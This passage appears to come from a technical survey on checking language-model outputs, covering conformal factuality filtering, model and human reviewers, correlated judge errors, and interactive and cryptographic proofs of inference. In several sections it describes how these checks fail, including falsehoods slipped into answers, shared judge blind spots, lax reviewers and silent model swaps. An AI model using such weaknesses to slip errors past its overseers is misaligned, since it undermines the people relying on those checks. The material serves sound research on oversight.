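Suppose people have labelled 99 other biographies. In one of them, two claims are incorrect, with support of 1 and 3, so its score is 4, the lowest threshold that removes both. If the 90th lowest of the 99 scores is also 4, the system deletes the last three claims about Hori. This leaves the claims that he is a Japanese actor and voice actor known for his work in anime and video games, which is also what the real system returned.

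Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 biographies, 50 questions from Google searches and 50 competition mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd-workers' labels from earlier research. Less than a third of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors, and raising this share to 80% required deleting about half of the claims. For the search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by 15 percentage points. For the mathematics problems, removing a tenth had a similar effect.

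They also split each set in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result was close to the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test half had only 25 answers.

A filtered answer can be useful even when it is incomplete. When GPT-4 was asked for the value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, it wrongly simplified the middle term to i and answered 3i. The system deleted that step and stopped at i + i⁻²⁵ + i, so the reader had only one term left to work out.

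The guarantee covers the list of claims, and it extends to the merged text only if merging adds nothing. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that using a language model to repair a filtered answer brings back the risk of invented claims. Showing the list beside the merged text would let readers compare them. Deleting claims can also do harm. If an answer says that a drug relieves pain and that it is dangerous with alcohol, removing the second claim leaves a text that is true but unsafe to rely on.

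Later steps in a mathematical argument depend on earlier ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which "p² is even" is justified only if the step "p² = 2q²" is still there. An existing variant of the method therefore also removes any step that depends on a removed one. With hand-designed confidence scores and targets above 90%, this variant deleted up to 60% of the correct claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues instead trained the scoring formula to retain as many correct claims as possible. This kept up to 141% more of them on mathematics problems. The guarantee still holds because the ordinary calibration procedure sets the final threshold.

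### Empty and uninformative answers

An empty answer contains no incorrect claims, so conformal factuality counts it as correct. The mathematics requires this, because there must be some level of caution for every question at which the output is correct. But it also makes the guarantee easy to satisfy. A program that returned nothing nine times out of ten would meet a 90% target even if all its other answers contained errors. If half of the answers are empty and 10% of all answers contain an error, then 20% of the non-empty answers contain an error.

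In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 wrote a detailed biography of a Colombian high jumper, and filtering removed everything except a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. A reader can at least recognise this as a form of abstention, but it is harder to see that an answer has failed when it keeps a few true but obvious claims.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested how much useful content survives filtering. They gave the models a reference text containing the information needed to answer, so an empty answer was always a failure. They used 601 biographies with matching Wikipedia pages, 1,050 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 search questions. The models that scored the claims ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. For targets between 75% and 95%, the researchers measured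 how many answers kept at least one claim, how many of those were free of errors, and how many still contained enough to answer the question. At the strictest targets, every scoring method kept few of the correct claims, and many answers were left empty.

Using a larger model to score the claims didn't reliably help. At a 95% target, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as Qwen3 with 32 billion on all three datasets. On biographies, an entailment model with only 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models. Entailment models are trained only to judge whether one text supports another, which is all a scorer has to do when it has a reference text. On mathematics problems, where support is harder to recognise, the language models kept more claims than the entailment model.

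Chen and colleagues say that running gpt-oss-20b, one of the language models, takes over 100 times as much computation as running the entailment model, but their own estimates give a factor of about 29. That is still a large saving for a step that the system repeats for every claim.

A looser guarantee would tolerate some errors in exchange for fuller answers. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that describe images, limits the average share of incorrect claims among those that remain. With a limit of 10%, the guarantee would hold even if every answer had one wrong claim out of ten. Mohri and Hashimoto tried a related relaxation, requiring only a set fraction of the claims in an answer to be correct, and found that it gained little.

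### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

The symmetry argument fails under distribution shift, when new cases come from a different source than the calibration set. Chen and colleagues created such a shift by changing which model wrote the answers. They calibrated the threshold on GPT-4 answers, using the 50 examples per dataset that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applied it to answers from small open models. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially at strict targets and most of all in mathematics. When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, some entailment scorers still met the target, but only by deleting many more correct claims. They did worse with Llama-3.2-3B. Developers therefore need new labels whenever they change the generator or the scorer.

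In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims with plausible falsehoods written by another model, gpt-5-nano. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply, even at 10% in mathematics. If an answer keeps five claims and the scorer can't distinguish the falsehoods from the other claims, replacing 10% of claims leaves about 59% (0.9⁵) of answers without a falsehood.

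Adding falsehoods to the calibration set in the same proportion restored the guarantee, but the threshold became so strict that far more answers were empty. If the calibration set contained too few falsehoods, the system still missed its target. In practice nobody knows the right proportion in advance, and someone trying to deceive the system can change that proportion at will.

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight small models on four datasets while varying temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, and quantization, which saves memory by storing a network's numbers less precisely. Changing these settings after calibration shifted the scores, so tests that kept them fixed substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use.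 A company that rents access to a model could therefore invalidate its customers' guarantees by switching to a more compressed version without telling them.

### Topics and users behind the average

A system can meet its target on average while failing badly on one topic. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) generated 300 answers in each of eight categories and calibrated a single threshold for all of them, aiming for 80% of answers to be error-free. The table shows the results of this threshold and of an adaptive method for the open model Gemma 3 12B, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

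| Category | Error-free, single threshold | Error-free, adaptive | Claims deleted, single threshold | Claims deleted, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
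| Movies | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

The single threshold meets the target on average, but someone who asks only about artworks gets an answer with an error about one time in three, instead of the promised one in five. Someone who asks only about movies loses correct claims unnecessarily.

A developer who knows the categories can address this by calibrating each one separately, which brought all eight close to 80% in this experiment. But each category needs its own labelled examples. At an error rate of 5%, a hundred topics would need at least 1,900 labelled examples in total, and a single user's questions may not fit any of those topics.

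The adaptive method doesn't need the categories. A small network estimates how strict the threshold should be from a numerical summary of the question. The system divides the scores by this estimate, then calibrates one threshold for the adjusted scores on examples that weren't used to train the network. The symmetry argument also applies to the adjusted scores, so the average guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor. The improvement for individual categories isn't guaranteed, because it depends on similar questions needing similar thresholds. Results also varied more from split to split than with the single threshold.

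With Gemma 3, each method also deleted more than 80% of the *correct* claims, leaving fewer than five claims per answer on average, even though the target allowed an error in one answer out of five.

A guarantee for each individual question would be better, but Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, cite earlier proofs that no method can provide one exactly without further assumptions. Most questions come up only once, so the calibration set contains no other examples of the same question, and a method needs some assumption to justify learning about one question from another.

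Ye and colleagues settle for a guarantee over features the developer chooses. If the features record whether a question is about law or medicine, for example, the guarantee holds separately for each subject. It doesn't hold separately for groups the features don't distinguish, such as questions about children's medicine.

Their system also returns a set of complete answers rather than a single filtered answer. The model writes several answers, a second model rates them, and the system returns those that pass a threshold. The guarantee is that at least one of them is correct. In a test on school mathematics problems, the model wrote five answers to each question, and the target was to return a correct answer for 95% of questions. The researchers divided the questions into five groups by difficulty. With a single threshold, the system returned a correct answer for only 80% of questions in the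 worst group and returned 4.7 answers per question on average. With the new method, it reached 88% in the worst group and returned 2.4 answers on average. The worst group still fell short of 95% because the chosen features described difficulty as a smooth curve, so the theorem didn't cover each group separately.

The method had a clear advantage over a single threshold, but in this test it had little advantage over returning only the answer that the second model rated best. That simpler method was right 96% of the time overall and 87% of the time in the worst group, and the user didn't have to choose between several answers.

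Ye and colleagues also offer a version that deals with unlucky calibration sets. It aims for a stricter target than the user's, so that the resulting threshold meets the user's target with high probability. The extra margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. Unlike the basic method, this version assumes that the probability of needing a given threshold changes smoothly.

### When none of the sampled answers is right

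Returning several answers can't help if all of them are wrong. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the lowest error rate that a model can reach with a given number of attempts, in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*. If a model writes 20 answers to each of 99 calibration questions, and all 20 are wrong for 12 of the questions, they estimate this minimum as 12/100, or 12%. Their rule for choosing a threshold also counts the new question as a possible failure, so in this example it can only meet targets of 13% or more.

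The tests used six sets of questions and five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The system generally missed targets below the estimated minimum and met those above it. More attempts lowered the minimum, but each additional attempt helped less. The guarantee is still an average over questions, so it doesn't protect users with unusual interests.

The practical value of such a set depends on whether the user can check the answers in it. A set of 20 programs that probably contains a correct one is very useful to a programmer who can run tests on them, but a patient who receives several conflicting diagnoses has no comparable way to choose.

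### What the labels measure

Conformal prediction guarantees agreement with whoever labelled the calibration set. Labelling thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another model to do it. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano, and compared its labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%, while the students agreed with each other on only 73%. The model can therefore replace a student about as well as another student could. But if two people disagree about more than a quarter of the claims, a target of 95% is more precise than the notion of correctness it is based on.

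The effect of labelling errors depends on their direction. Rubashevskii and colleagues took their labels from GPT-4o and checked 40 of them by hand. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a correct claim as incorrect. Such mistakes make the threshold stricter than necessary, so the user loses information but doesn't see more errors.

The opposite mistake, passing a false claim, undermines the guarantee. Suppose that 90% of filtered answers pass the labeller's check, each answer contains five claims, and each claim that passes has an independent 5% chance of being false. Then only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the answers that pass are entirely correct. Li and colleagues run this risk because they count an answer as right if a model rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more out of 1. An answer of "She was born in 1941" could pass when the reference answer is "She was born in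 1942", because the two sentences are very similar.

Adding more examples labelled in the same way gives a more precise estimate of how often the system agrees with the labeller, but it doesn't correct such mistakes. A developer can estimate how often the labels are wrong by having experts recheck a random sample of them, and the 3/n rule applies to that sample too. If the experts recheck 300 "correct" labels and find no errors, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such labels are wrong, provided that the experts themselves are right.

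## Review by people and by other models

Most outputs have no formal specification, and few developers label enough examples to calibrate a threshold. Usually a person, or increasingly another language model, reads the essay, program or diagnosis and decides whether to accept it. Reviewers can judge qualities that nobody has formalised, such as whether a summary is fair or an explanation is clear. But they make mistakes, so the chance that an approved output is correct depends partly on how many of the outputs they review are correct.

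### What an approval is worth

Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 70% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the reviewer accepts 665 of the 700 right ones and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so about 92% of the accepted answers are right. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, the same reviewer accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so only about 35% of the accepted answers are right.

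In general, if the generator is right with probability p, and the reviewer accepts right answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability w, the share of accepted answers that are right is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and people then graded the same answers. The two agreed on 88.3% of them. People considered 72% of the answers correct. The judge accepted 85% of those and 3% of the rest, so nearly 99% of the answers it accepted were correct. The judge was too strict and rejected many correct answers, but its approvals were reliable. A judge that was too lenient could have had the same agreement rate with less reliable approvals.

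Researchers use the term "false positive rate" both for w and for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the generator that is right 10% of the time, w is 20% and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 65%.

### Trying again until the reviewer accepts

When the reviewer rejects an answer, a program can ask the generator for new ones until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this can't make the accepted answers more reliable. On a given problem, every attempt has the same chance of being right and faces the same reviewer, so an answer accepted after many attempts is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first.

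Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a = pc be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and let s = pc + (1 − p)w be the probability that it is accepted at all. With up to N attempts, the program returns a right answer with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. With the generator that is right 10% of the time, a single attempt gives an accepted right answer 9.5% of the time and an accepted wrong one 18% of the time. Ten attempts raise these figures to 33% and 63%, but no number of attempts can raise the chance of an accepted right answer above 35%.

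When problems vary in difficulty, retrying makes the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the generator gets easy problems right 70% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and half the problems are of each kind. After one attempt at each problem, 76% of the accepted answers are right, because most of them are answers to easy problems. If the program keeps trying until every problem has an accepted answer, hard problems supply half of the accepted answers, and the share that are right drops to 63%.

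Stroebl and colleagues saw this effect in programming tasks. They used a short set of tests as the reviewer and a longer set to find out which programs were really correct. When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

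The limit disappears if w is zero, as it is for a sound proof checker, and a program can then retry as often as its resources allow. The argument also doesn't cover generators that use the reviewer's objections to improve the next attempt, since p then changes between attempts.

Changing the generator can change the reviewer's error rates too. On the same programming tasks, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A smaller share of the stronger model's accepted programs can still be wrong, because it makes far fewer mistakes. If the tests accept every correct program, a generator that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass will have errors in 12% of its accepted programs. A generator that is right 90% of the time and has 31% of its wrong programs pass will have errors in 3%.

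### Reviewers that fail together

Requiring a second reviewer to accept each answer can filter out more wrong answers, depending on how much the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. If each accepts 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 4%. For the generator that is right 10% of the time, this raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 35% to 71%. If both reviewers always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing.

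Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the rate at which both accept a wrong answer as

w₁w₂ + ρ√(w₁(1 − w₁)w₂(1 − w₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes on wrong answers. In the example, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the rate from 4% to 8%, and the share of accepted answers that are right is 56% instead of 71% (if their mistakes on right answers are still independent).

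Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

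Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. A standard formula equates k voters with an average correlation of φ to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same quality. The sentences came from a collection made to study human disagreement, so some of the "correct" verdicts are debatable.

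An average correlation between pairs of models also may not show how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) were missed by every model. On a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options, every model missed the same 12.7%. Any system that selects one of the models' answers, by voting or any other method, must fail on those questions. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, in which case the models may have been right.

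Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from either its text or its internal activity. With one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

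They also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Exactly one of the statements "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" is true, so if two models each accept both, they must share a mistake. Up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their text verdicts were false, and these contradictions alone were enough to certify a rate of at least 11%. The method can't detect a shared mistake when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent.

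People seem to err more independently of each other than models do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Extra reviewers are more useful when each lists specific errors and doesn't just give a verdict. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The combined list includes every error that at least one system noticed, whereas a majority vote would have discarded many of them. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information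 from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how much work it would take to check such a list.

### Model judges on hard tasks

Model judges do well on clear cases, so their average scores can be misleading. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were correct about 97% of the time overall but only 60–70% of the time on ambiguous items. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the commands that AI agents send to other software. Without a reference answer, judges agreed with the correct verdict on hard tasks 77–82% of the time, however capable they were.

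Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge proofs of olympiad-level problems that experts had already graded. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model accepted 87.7% of correct proofs and rejected 87.7% of flawed ones, and one proof in ten was correct, only 44% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

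The judges typically failed either by repeating the flawed reasoning and agreeing with it, or by supplying a missing argument themselves and then giving the proof credit for it. One prompt made use of this tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. But a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, mainly because the model started rejecting correct proofs.

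Asking several judges helps on some tasks and not on others. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. A judge chosen at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 96% and 53%. Voting hardly helped because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three cheap judges a reference proof and a marking scheme. Even when all three had to agree, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

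A judge this unreliable can still save experts time by filtering what they read. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) aim to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most a small share of correct ones. The number of accepted solutions an expert must read, on average, to find a correct one is 1 divided by the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

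Their system works in two steps. The first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. The second decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to make the solution wrong, which is easier than finding the error. They deliberately used weak models so that the problems would be hard for them. On research-level mathematics, with at most 5% of correct solutions wrongly rejected, repeated voting by gpt-oss-120b rejected 36% of wrong solutions. The two-step system rejected 58% with the same model, and 62% after extra training. If one solution in twenty were correct, an expert would have to read 20 solutions to find a correct one without a filter, about 14 with voting, and between 8 and 9 with the trained system.

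The system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it. An author who receives such a report can check the alleged mistake without trusting the system.

Most of these measurements come from models that developers have since replaced. Newer judges should make fewer mistakes, but the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that they will share more of the mistakes they still make.

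### People as reviewers

Help from a model can make people faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether court cases met the legal requirements for ruling against a defendant who hadn't responded. An assistant that pointed to the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, to about 94%. It also cut the time per requirement by 26%, or 13 seconds.

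That average includes cases where the assistant was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong, using 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Showing people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it got right. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Having people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers avoided this imbalance. Reviewers whose main job is to catch the model's mistakes may therefore do better if they give their own answer first.

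Experts also miss mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They changed few of their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI's ratings were right or wrong.

The table applies the formula for accepted answers to these measured rates. The last two columns show the share of accepted answers that would be right with generators of different quality.

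| Reviewer | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Generator right 70% of the time | Generator right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 20% | 92% | 35% |
| Model judge, legal answers | 85% | 3% | 98% | 75% |
| Random model judge, mathematics | 93% | 51% | 81% | 17% |
| Experts, assessments of teaching videos | 90% | 56% | 79% | 15% |

The rows show that some approvals add little. With the better generator, expert review would raise the share of right answers only from 70% to 79%. The rows are not a ranking, because the tasks differ and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

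How carefully reviewers check also depends on how many errors they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked business briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure in draft. The reviewers seem to have been language models following prompts, so the result may not carry over to people. When they knew the true error rate, they always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. They could easily have caught these errors, since they corrected the figure every time they looked up the relevant line. If people behave the same way, they will check less as generators improve, and each remaining error will be more likely to get through.

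### More findings than people can check

Models can now produce work much faster than people can check it. In 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in open-source software. By 22 May it had 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), and the software's maintainers had fixed 97.

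By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), and maintainers had fixed 629. Reviews had more than tripled, but the number of candidates that no outside firm had reviewed had still grown from 21,119 to 31,590. If both sets of figures cover the same work, the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day over those months while the models added about 91. At that rate, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog even if the models found nothing new.

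Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Partly for this reason, the backlog is starting to move to the maintainers. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, it sent 3,225 without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

The 94.2% figure is weak evidence about the unreviewed candidates. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, and the security company Echo warned, according to Help Net Security, that the candidates reviewed by May were probably not a random sample. The figure also counts real flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic (2026) explains in its dashboard notes that some totals fell in November because many reported flaws turned out to be duplicates of its own findings.

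Reviewers must also judge how severe a confirmed flaw is. Mythos rated eight of the first 27 flaws with public identifiers as critical, but only one of those ratings held up. In one case, an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit the flaw, and the maintainers rated it low. Severity depends on how people run the software, which the source code doesn't fully reveal. Maintainers can judge it even though no formal definition of severity covers every case.

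### Auditing the reviewers

When reviewers are scarce, a check that takes few resources can decide the clear cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) used a fallible scorer for mathematics answers and sent only uncertain ones to a second check that was more reliable but took more resources. On easy and medium problems, most scores were close to 0 or 1, so the system could skip most of the second checks with little loss of accuracy. But a wrong answer that gets a confident score never reaches the second check. Measuring how often this happens requires sending some of the confident cases there too.

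A company can also audit its reviewers the way a developer audits labels, by having better-informed people recheck a random sample of accepted outputs. This bounds the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, but again only on average.

The guarantee also lapses when the questions or the generator change. An audit of the reviewer in the worked example might find that 8% of accepted answers are wrong. If users then start asking harder questions, which the generator gets right only 10% of the time, 65% of accepted answers will be wrong even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Iyengar recommends measuring the reviewer again whenever the generator changes, and Kim and colleagues advise checking each combination of model and judge against known answers. They found that judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have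 made the same mistake.

The reviewers can also change, through fatigue, staff turnover or growing trust in the generator. A company can test them by planting known errors among the outputs, as *EduPanel* did, although *Counting the Bandages* warns that reviewers may catch planted errors more often than natural ones. The auditors also need to be able to catch errors that the first reviewers missed. A second model with the same blind spots would approve the same wrong answers, and the audit would understate the error rate.

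For qualities such as fairness or clarity, there may be no one better informed than the reviewers to check their judgments. An audit can then measure only how often reviewers agree with each other or with the work's intended audience. A publisher can still use an editor's rate of agreement with readers to decide whether to trust that editor's judgment of clarity, because a text is clear enough for its purpose if nearly all its intended readers find it clear.

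## Interactive proofs and debate before a weaker checker

A reviewer who can question the author, rather than only read the finished answer, may be able to check work they could never have done themselves. Complexity theorists have studied such exchanges since the 1980s and have shown that a checker with little computing power can detect false claims from a far more powerful system, as long as the question has a formally defined answer.

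### Questions the prover cannot predict

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can do only modest computations, and it ends the conversation by accepting or rejecting. Like any checker, the verifier should be complete and sound. Amit and colleagues require both properties for every input: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of the correct output, and no prover can convince it of a wrong one with probability above s, the soundness error.

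The verifier's questions have to be random. If the prover could predict them, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the result would be an ordinary certificate.

The sumcheck protocol shows what randomness adds. An example is the claim that three of the four ways of setting x and y to true or false make "x or y" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression g(x, y) = x + y − xy is 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so the claim is that g's four values add up to 3.

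1. The prover adds up the two values of y but leaves x open, and sends the result, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1. The verifier checks that this formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random x between 1 and 1,000, say 5. The formula gives 6, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends g(5, y) = 5 − 4y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
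4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and works out g(5, 7) for itself. Both formulas give −23, so it accepts.

A prover that falsely claims a total of four has to start with a line different from the true one, such as 2x + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x almost always leaves the prover with another false claim. The same happens in the next round, and the prover escapes detection with probability at most 2 in 1,000. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5, it could choose a false line that has the correct value at x = 5.

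With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings to add up, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. Longer formulas give curves that can cross more often, so the verifier has to choose from a larger range of numbers. The prover can also show that a count is zero. For example, it can show that there is no way to split some players into three teams that keeps all rivals apart. No known type of certificate for this claim is always short. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

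The honest prover may need an impractical amount of time. For a narrower class of problems, researchers have built "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover's work is also manageable. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes another variant, in which two provers cannot talk to each other and the verifier can check their answers against each other. Apart from reading the input, the verifier's work then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

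### Models that learn to prove their answers

An interactive proof needs an honest prover. Amit and colleagues train a model for this role and call it a self-proving model. The fixed verifier is sound on every input, but the model's success rate in convincing it is only an average over inputs.

Researchers tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A wrong answer fails at least one of the two checks whatever coefficients the model supplies, so the soundness error is zero.

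Amit and colleagues trained small networks, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

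With the second kind of training, more than a third of the answers were right but had no valid proof. Letting the model first write out some steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the coefficients, nearly eliminated such cases. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when the verifier accepted its proof, needed no example proofs but took more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for each model with intermediate steps.

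The verifier in this experiment asks no questions, so the proof is an ordinary certificate. The results show that a network can learn to produce certificates, but the experiment doesn't test how well the network would answer a verifier's questions. The method also requires a separate model for each task.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which is now widely used, as an implementation of their second training method. It has made models better at mathematics and programming, but using a checker only in training does not guarantee that a later answer is correct. To get that guarantee, the user has to run the checker on that answer too.

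A handwritten verifier also needs a specification. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained verifiers, which could extend the approach to tasks that lack a specification. But the soundness of such a verifier depends on how well its training worked.

### Proving which model produced an output

A model's own arithmetic is a formal computation, so it is always possible to prove something about it. A customer who sends a question to a hosted model can't tell whether the company ran the advertised model or a cheaper one. A cryptographic proof of inference lets the customer check. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. With each answer, it then proves that those weights produced the output from the customer's prompt.

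The prover can produce the proof without interacting with the customer. It computes each "random" question from a hash, a scrambled summary of everything it has sent so far, and saves the whole exchange to a file. The prover can only get an easier question by repeatedly trying different messages, so the proof is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the sumcheck protocol in this way for open models. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Across the tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof file for that sequence is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic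 Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper proposes a lighter protocol that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only the values along a path through the network. This is far faster, but the spot check can miss a change outside that path.

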